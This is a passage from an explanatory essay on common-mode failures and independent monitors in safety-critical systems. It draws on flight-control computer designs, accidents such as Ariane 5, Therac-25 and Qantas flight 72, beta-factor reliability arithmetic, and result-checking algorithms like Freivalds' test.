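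The three computers also compare their results, and each one passes on the middle value. If they calculate elevator positions of 3.0, 3.1 and 9.0 degrees, all three send 3.1. The wrong value has almost no effect, and this step needs no threshold. The computers also use the middle value when they have three measurements of the same quantity. For example, if one of the three radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, reads 500 feet when the aircraft is at 200, the computers use the middle reading. If only two altimeters are left and they differ by more than a set amount, the computers ignore both.

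The Boeing aircraft has enough lanes that an airline may fly it for 10 days with two of the nine not working, provided that they are in different computers, or for one day with a whole computer not working.

*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) summarises a 2001 paper by Y. C. Yeh, a Boeing flight control engineer. According to this summary, the three lanes of each computer use different processors (the Intel 80486, the Motorola 68040 and the AMD 29050), so they also need different compilers for the programming language Ada. Bartley's description of the nine lanes as identical can therefore apply only to their job.

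Hill (1997) says in *Comments on aspects of Mary Schiavo's book "Flying Blind, Flying Safe"* that Boeing originally planned to make the software different as well, by writing the program in three languages. After long study and discussion, Boeing chose to write one program in Ada and compile it for all three processors. Ashmore and colleagues say that different teams developed the software for each lane, which is hard to reconcile with a single program. Hill's account is probably more reliable on this point because he was the chief engineer for the 777's embedded software.

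The clearest explanation of the change comes from the 7J7, an earlier airliner that Boeing never put into production. Ashmore and colleagues cite a 1988 article in which Yeh reported that separate teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they irreparably lost their independence. Every answer gives the teams a common interpretation, which may be wrong. The twenty-version university experiment also drew many questions, so Boeing's experience is easy to believe. Separate programs might still have been useful, because teams that agree on the requirements can make different coding mistakes.

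Some critics suspected Boeing of taking a shortcut. Hill recalls that *Computer Weekly* quoted experts who said Boeing had "defied the principles" of dissimilar redundancy. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reported that Boeing had abandoned "a conservative development strategy" for the control system as it hurried to meet its delivery deadline, and that the final version of the key software arrived 11 months late. That strategy may not have been the plan to use three languages, and Hill considered the newspaper's coverage biased and full of errors. Hill also says that the change to one language raised Boeing's costs in the short term, so the company was probably not trying to save money, though it could have been trying to save time.

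The main differences between the two designs are as follows.

| | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Main digital computers | 2 ELACs and 3 SECs | 3 identical computers |
| Lanes in each computer | 2 | 3 |
| Processors in one computer | One model | Three models |
| Software in one computer | Two different programs | One program, three compilers |
| If one lane disagrees | The computer disconnects | The other two lanes exclude it |
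| Simpler fallback | SECs, then mechanical controls | Mainly analogue electronics |

Each design can catch errors that the other may miss. If a programmer typed the wrong variable name in a control law, the two lanes of an Airbus computer would probably disagree, but all nine lanes of the 777 would make the same mistake. If a processor had a fault in its arithmetic, the 777's lanes would disagree, but both lanes of an Airbus computer might be wrong together. Hasso Plattner Institute's *Dependable Systems* (2010), a set of lecture slides, lists the design errors Boeing considers most likely. Mistaken requirements and misunderstandings come first, followed by errors in software design and coding, and faulty semiconductor parts come fourth. If the list is in order of likelihood, the 777's different processors protect against one of the less likely errors.

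Like Airbus, Boeing backs up its complicated control laws with simpler systems. Four units of mainly analogue electronics normally carry out the primary computers' commands, but in "direct" mode they don't use those commands. Cables also connect the pilots' controls to two of the spoilers on the wings. These fallbacks are free of the mistakes in the complicated control laws, but if every lane follows the same mistaken requirement, comparing the lanes won't activate them.

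## When has the check failed along with the system?

Accident investigations can show in detail what a system and its check shared, what the check detected, and what engineers changed afterwards. They can't show how often a check fails, because few people investigate the occasions when it works. Investigators have explained three cases in which the check failed along with the system, involving a rocket, a radiation machine and an airliner. The official investigation of a fourth case, on another airliner, was still open in May 2026.

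### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, broke up on 4 June 1996 about half a minute after lift-off. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's official report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the loss to the two inertial reference systems, which measured the rocket's attitude and movement. They had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran on standby so that the main computer could switch to it if the active one failed.

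Most of the units' software came from the Ariane 4. One routine aligned the sensors before lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, this allowed the countdown to restart quickly after a late hold, which happened once, in 1989. The routine served no purpose in flight on the Ariane 5, but the designers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

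During the flight, the routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as the Ariane 4, so the number became too large. The standby unit failed first, and the active unit failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later.

Both units detected the error. Their specification required the processor to report any such error, store the details and shut down. This rule makes sense if a part has broken, but here the fault was in the software, so it shut down two units that had nothing physically wrong with them. The Board blames the rule on a culture in the Ariane programme "of only addressing random hardware failures". The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation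 that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so far from its direction of travel that the air tore it apart.

Detecting an error helps only if the system can then do something safer. The self-check caught the error in both units, but ignoring it would probably have been safer, since nothing in flight needed the routine's result. The detection would still count as a success in a coverage figure.

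The project's reviews and tests missed the fault too. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error, but they protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed the values could not get too large, and partly to limit the processor's workload. Nobody appears to have checked this belief against the Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification. The tests of the complete flight control system simulated the units instead of using the real ones.

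The Board recommended switching the routine off at lift-off, testing real equipment with realistic flight data, and never letting a sensor stop sending its best estimate. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* announced simulations of real trajectories on the units' electronics and a review of how the rocket handles double failures. None of the Board's 14 recommendations explicitly calls for a second, separately written program.

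### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six people, some of whom died. Nobody officially investigated the accidents, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) pieces together an account from lawsuits and government records.

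The Therac-20, an earlier machine, had electronic circuits separate from the computer to monitor the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks to keep it from operating unsafely. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied more on software for these jobs in the Therac-25 and did not carry over all the hardware protection. The software that set up a treatment therefore also did much of the checking.

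In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The program stored the mode in a variable with two halves, one for the position of a turntable in the beam's path and the other for the beam settings. If an operator corrected the mode while the program was still setting the magnets, which took about eight seconds, the program applied the correction to the turntable but not to the beam settings. The software apparently did not check that the two matched. The screen showed the settings as "verified" and the beam as ready.

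When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which meant that the dose was either too high or too low. It also displayed a delivered dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. The patient had received an overdose, which Leveson and Turner report was later put by simulations at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, when the prescribed dose was 180. The operator was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later. A second patient at the same clinic died after an identical malfunction in April.

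The dose reading was probably low because the radiation overwhelmed the detectors. An AECL engineer later said they had saturated, meaning they had reached the limit of what they could measure. If so, this monitor was least reliable when the dose was highest.

The Therac-20 is an unusually good comparison for the Therac-25 because its software contained the same fault. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20's fuses and circuit breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it. Frank Borger, a physicist there, found that the students' odd ways of editing the settings triggered the fault. The protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so no patient was in danger. The two machines differed in other ways, but the Therac-20's record is strong evidence that an independent monitor would have prevented the Tyler deaths.

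The Therac-20's protective circuits had also hidden the software fault. The fault caused no injuries on that machine, so AECL could reuse parts of the software without knowing that they were unsafe on a machine with less hardware protection. Leveson and Turner call it naive to assume that software is safe because it has been used extensively, since safety depends on the system around it. The Ariane 5's designers made a similar mistake by reusing software that had been safe only on the Ariane 4's trajectory.

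AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justification. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, the company blamed a switch, modified it and claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. Four more overdoses followed, the last in January 1987. The US Food and Drug Administration had declared the machine defective eight months earlier, and AECL was still revising its plan to correct it. AECL recalled the machines that year and made extensive changes, including hardware safeguards against software errors.

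### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when it suddenly pitched nose-down and threw people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

Two minutes earlier, one of the aircraft's three ADIRUs had begun sending brief false readings, or spikes. Some concerned the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight control computers lower the nose.

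For most measurements, these computers used the middle of the three ADIRUs' values, as the Boeing 777's computers do. Airbus made an exception for the angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong together, which makes the middle value wrong even if sensor 1 on the left is correct. A test flight in December 1991 exposed a problem of this kind, and Airbus redesigned the algorithm.

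The new algorithm used the average of sensors 1 and 2. If either differed too much from the middle value of all three, the computer kept using its last good value for 1.2 seconds. It then accepted the next readings without comparing them. The following simplified example uses figures from Airbus's simulation of the accident and assumes that sensor 3 agreed with sensor 2.

| Time since the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensors 2 and 3 | Value the computer used |
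|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds (first spike) | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1 second (between spikes) | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds (second spike) | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° |

The computer responded to the value of 26 degrees by moving the elevators 10 degrees nose-down. The captain's stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

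Different teams wrote the command and monitor software, but they worked from the same specification, so both lanes used this algorithm and accepted the second spike. Comparing the two lanes could not show that the algorithm was wrong.

The monitor lane did detect a fault about two seconds after the aircraft began to pitch down, but only because the lanes' clocks were not synchronised. The lanes read the spikes at slightly different moments and so calculated slightly different elevator positions. Both lanes calculated a nose-down movement and differed only in its timing. If their timing had matched exactly, the monitor might not have detected a fault.

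The second primary computer, which used the same algorithm, then took over the elevators from the first. Less than three minutes later, more spikes caused a second, weaker pitch-down. One of the dissimilar secondary computers took over the elevators only after the second primary computer had also detected a fault.

Two other checks had already missed the false readings. The ADIRU's self-tests marked some of its data as invalid, but not the angle of attack. The flight control computers would have rejected the unit's air data for the rest of the flight if a spike had lasted more than a second, but none did. Checks with this kind of delay commonly miss intermittent faults.

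In its safety assessment, Airbus had found only one way a false nose-down order could happen, which was for two ADIRUs to give wrong values at the same time. Airbus told the ATSB that its engineers had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle them. They knew spikes occurred, but expected very few on any one flight. The ADIRU manufacturer's list of possible failures didn't include repeated spikes either.

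This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours. The ATSB considers that rate acceptable under the certification rules for a failure of this severity. But Airbus's target was less than one in a billion hours, and the observed rate is roughly 36 times that limit, although one event is too few for a reliable estimate.

Within eight days, Airbus told crews to switch off an ADIRU that showed signs of this failure. It then redesigned the algorithm. According to ATSB (2011), the new version has no 1.2-second memory and rejects a source whose readings keep jumping. The redesign removed the known mistake but did not give the two lanes separate specifications. Airbus's A320 and A380 used different algorithms that lacked this memory, so the spikes would not have affected them significantly.

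### JetBlue flight 1230

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet and lost about 100 feet. Twenty-two people had minor injuries. According to the preliminary text from the US National Transportation Safety Board, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), an Airbus assessment identified "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor".

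*Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation authority BEA, adds preliminary information from the United States. The pitch-down lasted about four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened while control was passing from one ELAC to the other. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) cites a service report that the second ELAC was faulty and had since been replaced.

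On 28 November 2025, European and US regulators ordered airlines to follow Airbus's instructions for the affected computers. A320-family aircraft with a recent version of the ELAC software, L104, had to return to the previous version, L103+, according to Daniels (2026) in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, an article for the Safety-Critical Systems Club. Airbus had determined that L104 was vulnerable to single event upsets, in which a high-energy particle flips a bit in a computer's memory or processor. The European directive also prohibits putting an affected ELAC back on a corrected aircraft, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

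The reason for the change is less clear. The NTSB's preliminary text doesn't mention the monitor lane. An ELAC normally hands over control when it disconnects, so the monitor lane may have detected a fault and disconnected the computer too late to prevent the pitch-down. The published facts are also consistent with the handover itself disturbing the aircraft.

A particle strike should not normally defeat a pair of lanes, because it would change a value in only one of them and the two would then disagree. Daniels, an engineer who has worked on safety-critical software for nearly 45 years, suspects that L104 added functions that the other lane did not cross-check. The software may also have lacked protection of its own. On the A380's landing gear, Daniels's team stored three copies of every critical value so that the program could find and repair a damaged one. Daniels presents this explanation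 as a guess. If it is right, the check failed because the monitor did not cover everything the command lane did, not because the two lanes shared a fault.

Whether radiation was involved is also uncertain. Airbus's finding that L104 was vulnerable doesn't show that a particle struck this ELAC on that flight, and the NTSB's preliminary text does not mention radiation. A changed bit may leave no physical damage. In the Qantas flight 72 investigation, the ATSB likewise did not have enough evidence to decide whether a particle strike had triggered the ADIRU's fault.

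### Two failures that a different computer survived

Traverse and colleagues report two flights on which every computer of one type failed. On an A320, the air conditioning broke down and both ELACs overheated. A batch of these computers contained a component whose temperature range did not quite match the specification. On an A340, the failure of a single component disabled the logic of all three primary computers until a reset restored them.

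The Airbus engineers cite both cases as proof that a second type of computer is worth having, although they don't describe how the secondary computers took over or what the company changed afterwards. Their account is a few sentences in a conference paper, while the ATSB's report on Qantas flight 72 runs to nearly 300 pages. The tripped fuses in Chicago seemed only a nuisance until Borger investigated them. Because successful protection attracts much less attention than an accident, the published record probably makes independent protection look less effective than it is.

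On both Airbus flights, the failed computers stopped working, which is easy to detect. The Ariane 5's active unit also signalled that it had failed, but the only replacement was a copy with the same fault. The Qantas aircraft had two secondary computers of a different type. They could not prevent either pitch-down, because the primary computers were still working and the comparison between their lanes did not show that the pitch-down command was wrong until the aircraft had carried it out.

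## How much credit should a partly independent check get?

The two flights on which Airbus's second type of computer proved useful can't show how much safer it makes the whole fleet. Engineers can estimate such a benefit by testing the complete system, or by testing each part and combining the results. Testing the complete system takes too long if failures must be very rare, and combining the results requires an assumption about how often the parts fail together.

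### How long would a test have to last?

Aviation authorities want a flight-critical system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. If a system's failure rate is r per hour, its chance of passing a test of T hours without failing is e^(−rT). That chance drops to 5% when rT is about 3, so a tester who wants 95% confidence needs

test hours ≈ 3 / failure rate = 3 billion hours

This is about 342,000 years for one computer, or 34 years for 10,000 computers running at once. Butler and Finelli (1991) made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They also considered repairing faults as testers find them. They extended the trend from an earlier experiment and estimated that one program would need about 17 repairs to reach the target. Finding the last of those faults would take 42 years, even if the program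 handled only one input a minute in service and the testers worked 1,000 times faster.

Suppose three versions of a program run once a second and decide by majority vote, and each is wrong once in a million runs. If they fail independently, their failure probabilities can be multiplied, and the vote goes wrong about once in 93 million hours. If they always fail together, it goes wrong about once in 278 hours. Each version is equally reliable in both cases, so testing the versions one at a time can't show which case applies.

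Measuring how often the versions fail together is as hard as testing the whole system. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually did so once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and anyone who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of 1,000. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can disprove independence among programs that fail fairly often, but no practical experiment could confirm it at the low failure rates aviation requires.

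More modest claims are feasible to demonstrate. About 30,000 realistic demands without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

### The beta factor

Industrial safety engineers often give a second channel partial credit by using a beta factor. Beta is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with its partner. If two channels each fail on demand with probability p, then

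P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands (p) and 5% of those failures come from causes that affect both channels (β). Shared causes then make both channels fail 50 times in a million demands, and coincidence adds about one more. Independent channels would fail together once in a million. The second channel therefore reduces failures about 20-fold instead of 1,000-fold. Making each channel ten times more reliable would make the pair only about ten times more reliable, because nearly all joint failures come from shared causes, whose rate is βp.

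The oil and gas industry long took its betas from expert judgement and nuclear data. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, checked them against about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations. They suggest betas of 11 to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5 to 7% in a 2013 handbook. At 12%, the two channels in the example would fail together about 121 times in a million demands. Some installations had no common-cause failures in a given type of equipment, while others had a great many.

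For shutdown valves, 68 of the 279 dangerous hidden failures (24%) belonged to common-cause events, but the suggested beta is only 12%. A lower figure is reasonable for a redundant pair, because a cause that disables several valves may leave one of the pair working.

Software has no comparable handbook. If the overlaps of about 1.8% among the 1986 student programs and 15% among the AI agents' programs were treated as betas, they would justify roughly 55-fold and 7-fold credit, respectively. Bishop puts the average gain from a voting trio at about 4-fold in the NASA experiment and 13-fold in a later flight-control experiment. If two copies of the same program receive the same inputs, their beta for software faults is 100%. These results vary too widely to justify assuming a beta of 5% for software because valves once had that value.

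### A monitor that may be perfect

Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software had no faults, so the requirement was a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how much credit a secondary system like this deserves if it is probably perfect, meaning that no design mistake will ever make it fail when needed.

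Call the complicated channel A and the simple one B. The reactor is unprotected only if both fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, both fail on the same demand at most 10 times in a million demands.

Engineers can't normally multiply two channels' failure probabilities to get the probability that both fail, because demands that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. But whether channel B contains a fault doesn't change between easy and hard demands. So if A's probability of failure and B's probability of containing a fault are both known, A's failure on a particular demand gives no further information about whether B contains a fault.

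Zhao and colleagues compare this to drawing balls from two urns. One urn holds every demand the plant could face, and each new demand is a draw from it. The other holds every version of B that the developers might have built, and they drew from it only once.

Littlewood and Rushby get this simplicity by making a very pessimistic assumption, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of imperfection then enters the calculation in the same way as beta, but it means something different. A beta of 1% means that every plant has some undetected failures, whereas a 1% chance of imperfection means that a fleet using the same design for B will most likely have none, with a small chance that B is faulty at every plant.

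### How doubt brings dependence back

Nobody knows either probability exactly, and a reason to doubt one may be a reason to doubt the other. If A fails in testing, an assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the reactor and built the same misunderstanding into B.

Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the reactor well or badly:

| | A fails | B is imperfect | Product |
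|---|---|---|---|
| Understood well | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.1 in a million |
| Understood badly | 0.0019 | 0.019 | 36.1 in a million |
| Average | 0.001 | 0.01 | 18.1 in a million |

The correct average is 18.1 in a million, higher than the 10 in a million given by multiplying the two average probabilities, because the bad cases for A and B occur together. The assessor must therefore average the products.

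Littlewood and Rushby suggest putting all such shared doubts into one number, C, and assuming that the whole system fails if they turn out to be justified:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

They propose 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. With the same figures for A and B as before, the total is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. If A and B were so good that their product fell to 1 in 100 million, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000, so improving the channels further would earn almost no extra credit.

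A later method by Littlewood and Povyakalo avoids C by multiplying the two claimed probabilities and adding the assessor's doubts about them. An assessor who is 95% sure that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% sure that B has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, can be at least 85% sure that the pair fails less than once in 100 million. The method is correct, but it leaves up to a 15% chance that the pair is worse than claimed, perhaps far worse.

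The evidence for B's perfection has to come mainly from analysing its design. Zhao and colleagues point out that a program with a fault that very rarely causes failures would probably pass a long test too. Under their most cautious assumptions, even an endless run of successes doesn't raise confidence in perfection. They therefore relax the claim to "quasi-perfect", which means B's failure probability is too small to matter over the system's lifetime. A reactor that needs its protection system twice a year for 50 years makes about 100 demands, so a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand gives a 99% chance of no failures.

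### What false alarms cost

At Sizewell B, either channel can shut the reactor down, so a second channel adds a second source of needless shutdowns. A pure monitor has the same drawback. Littlewood and Rushby give a limit for the rate at which failures get past it:

undetected failures per hour ≤ M + (system failures per hour) × P(monitor is imperfect)

M covers failures of parts that the system and monitor share, such as sensors. The false alarm rate has a similar formula, but the system's low failure rate doesn't reduce it, because a false alarm can happen at any time.

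Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 hours and its monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Leaving M aside, failures get past the monitor at most once in 100 million hours. Suppose also that the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that causes false alarms, and that such a fault would cause one every 1,000 hours. The expected rate is then one false alarm in a million hours, which is 100 times the upper bound on the rate of undetected failures. These false alarms are harmless if they only make a pilot check a gauge.

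On American Airlines flight 903 in May 1997, a monitor's false alarm temporarily blanked the main flight displays while the pilots were trying to recover from a stall. The monitor on the Airbus A300 treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as its designers intended, so proving that its software matched the specification would not have prevented the reset.

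Attempts to prevent false alarms can also destroy a monitor's independence. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault in the computer controlling the fuel pumps kept its commands from reaching them. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had better data. The alarm therefore worked only if the fuel computers' failure had already been detected.

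### What regulators accept

Aviation regulators give credit for independence mainly by relaxing the development requirements for one part. Under ARP4754, the industry's guidelines for developing aircraft systems, level A is the strictest development level. Littlewood and Rushby note that a level A system can consist of a main channel built to level C and a monitor built to level A. This can save a lot of money, because the main channel is usually much more complicated than its monitor.

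DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, is more cautious about separately written programs. According to Ashmore and colleagues, it treats them as extra protection on top of its other requirements, because engineers usually can't measure how much protection the differences between the programs provide. ARP4761, a guide to safety assessment, contains methods for finding parts that might fail together, but it doesn't describe how to protect software against such failures.

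One criterion in MIL-HDBK-516C, a US military handbook, limits the probability of a common-mode failure to one in a billion, unless the buyer specifies another figure. Engineers verify this with fault trees and hazard analysis. Butler and Finelli's argument implies that no feasible test could confirm that a system meets the limit.

British nuclear assessors limit the credit instead. Their guidance recommends claiming no better than 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults, the source of Littlewood and Rushby's value for C. Zhao and colleagues cite a claim of one in a billion for the combined safety systems of the UK's European Pressurised Reactor. That claim is believable only if almost nothing could disable those systems together.

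Since 1993, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission policy has required applicants to consider a software fault that disables every copy of a digital safety system. A plant that could not cope with such a fault needs a different kind of backup. In 2023 the commission also began to let applicants use risk assessments to argue that a particular system needs no such backup.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. A carmaker can divide a level D requirement between two parts and develop each to level B, if an analysis shows that they are sufficiently independent. The limits on random hardware failures stay the same.

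Rules based on levels avoid false precision, but they give the same relief to any pair of parts that passes the analysis, whether the parts share 1% or 10% of their failures.

### Mobileye's multiplication

Mobileye, an Israeli company that develops self-driving systems, multiplies probabilities to reduce the driving needed for validation. It has built one test car that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). A production car would combine the two subsystems, each of which builds its own complete picture of the road. Mobileye states that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, validation would therefore take tens of thousands of hours instead of hundreds of millions. Another company page, *AV safety demands true redundancy*,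 puts the larger figure at only millions.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (Weast, 2020), written for Intel, Mobileye's owner at the time, uses a goal of at most one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours. At 30 miles per hour, that is 300 million miles of driving (Weast's figure of 30 billion is a mistake). If each subsystem fails once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, which is ten times better than the goal.

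Weast assumes this independence without demonstrating it. The following table shows how much depends on it.

| Share of one subsystem's failures that the other shares | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|
| None, except by chance | 100 million hours |
| 0.1% | 9 million hours |
| 1% | 1 million hours |
| 5% | 200,000 hours |
| 12% | 83,000 hours |

To meet the goal, the share must be slightly below 0.1%, far lower than the betas measured for valves and gas detectors. If the share were 12%, the car would be only slightly safer than human drivers, who by Weast's estimate cause an injury about once every 50,000 hours.

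Showing that the share is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures of the camera subsystem, none of them shared. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that means 30 million hours of driving, the same amount needed to test the combined system against the goal directly. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test...*, reach the same result using the correlation between two subsystems' errors, which for rare failures is almost the same as beta. A correlation of 0.01 limits the reduction in test data to about 100-fold, and proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system.

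They also measured the correlation between pairs of neural networks that classify small pictures, which was about 0.7 for networks trained on the same examples. Training each network on different examples reduced it to 0.58 for handwritten letters and about 0.65 for photographs of animals and vehicles, while changing the network's design made almost no difference. Showing networks the same three-dimensional digits from different angles, as a stand-in for different sensors, lowered the correlation further but did not make the errors independent. These networks were wrong on roughly 10 to 34% of pictures and none used radar or lidar, so their correlations are not an estimate of Mobileye's.

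Mobileye's own theory allows for some dependence. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) assumes only that joint failures are at most c times as frequent as they would be under independence, and concludes that about 100,000 examples can replace a billion. Someone still has to show that c is small. To meet the goal in Weast's calculation, c can be at most 10. In the 1986 experiment, the corresponding figure for an average pair of programs was about 35.

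Mobileye has a better case for independence than those programmers had, because its sensors work on different physical principles. Mud on a lens doesn't affect radar, and a metal plate in the road that confuses radar may look ordinary to a camera. But heavy rain or fog can impair both cameras and lidar, and both subsystems may struggle with an object that was rare in their training data. The finished car also has a single driving policy, the software that decides what to do, and neither subsystem's sensing tests would reveal a mistake in it.

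If the car brakes whenever either subsystem detects an obstacle, it also brakes for false alarms from both. Weast considers needless braking merely uncomfortable as long as other drivers keep a safe distance, but notes that people often follow too closely.

A smaller claim would be much easier to support. If the camera failed 60 times in about 600,000 hours of driving with both subsystems recording, and none of those failures were shared, we could be 95% confident that the overlap is below 5%. Both subsystems would then fail together at most about once in 200,000 hours, a 20-fold improvement on either subsystem alone.

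## Are there checks that need no second opinion?

Some checks catch almost every wrong answer, whatever mistake produced it. Their miss rate is tiny on every input, so it matters much less whether the same inputs are hard for both the system and its monitor. A mathematical proof establishes this miss rate, so nobody has to count how often the two fail together.

### Testing a product without recalculating it

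In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a check of this kind for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the usual way to multiply two tables with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications of single numbers. Suppose a program returns C as the product of A and B. Freivalds' test generates a random vector r, a column of n numbers that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is correct, the two always match.

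In this 2 × 2 case, a semicolon starts a new row:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 51]

The last number in C should be 50. If r is (1, 1), then B × r = (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15), and multiplying this by A gives (1 × 11 + 2 × 15, 3 × 11 + 4 × 15) = (41, 93). But C × r is (41, 94), so the test catches the mistake. There are four possible vectors:

| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
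|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

This wrong product passes half the time, and no wrong product of any size can pass more often. If an entry in C is wrong and every number in r is fixed except the one that multiplies that entry, changing that number from 0 to 1 shifts the gap between the two sides by the size of the error. The gap therefore can't be zero for both values.

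Each new random vector halves the maximum chance that a wrong product passes, so after twenty trials that chance is at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, twenty trials take about 60 million multiplications, while calculating the product the usual way takes a billion.

This argument does not depend on how the program works or why it went wrong. If a program gets one product in 1,000 wrong, at most about one in a billion will get past the test, even if all the failures fall on the hardest inputs.

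The program must not be able to predict the random numbers, though, and a faulty generator that produced only zeros would make every answer pass. The arithmetic also has to be exact, because rounding brings back the problem of choosing a tolerance. Since both sides of the comparison use the same A and B, the test can't detect that somebody entered the wrong tables.

### Checkers that must be faster than the program

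Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, developed a general theory of such checks. Their checker examines one answer from a program and may run the program again on other inputs. It has to meet two conditions, each with a probability as close to 1 as the user wants:

- If the program is right on every input, the checker accepts the answer.
- If the answer is wrong, the checker raises an alarm.

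When the answer is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept the answer or raise an alarm. A false alarm about one answer therefore nearly always means that the program has a real fault elsewhere.

Blum and Kannan also require the checker to run in asymptotically less time than the program. As the inputs grow, the ratio of the checker's running time to the program's must approach zero, not counting the time the program spends on the checker's extra calls to it. The checker then doesn't have enough time to solve the problem itself, so it has to do something different. Without this rule, it could simply solve the problem again and repeat the program's mistakes. One participant in the 1990 experiment on self-checks did that by rewriting a whole program, and the rewrite caught only 16% of the original's failures.

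Freivalds' test obeys the rule because its work grows only as n². *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a much faster multiplication method from OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematics. That method still needs roughly n^2.25 steps, so the test would obey the rule there too. Speed alone does not make a check sound. The plausibility checks on the Valladolid programs were very fast but missed most failures.

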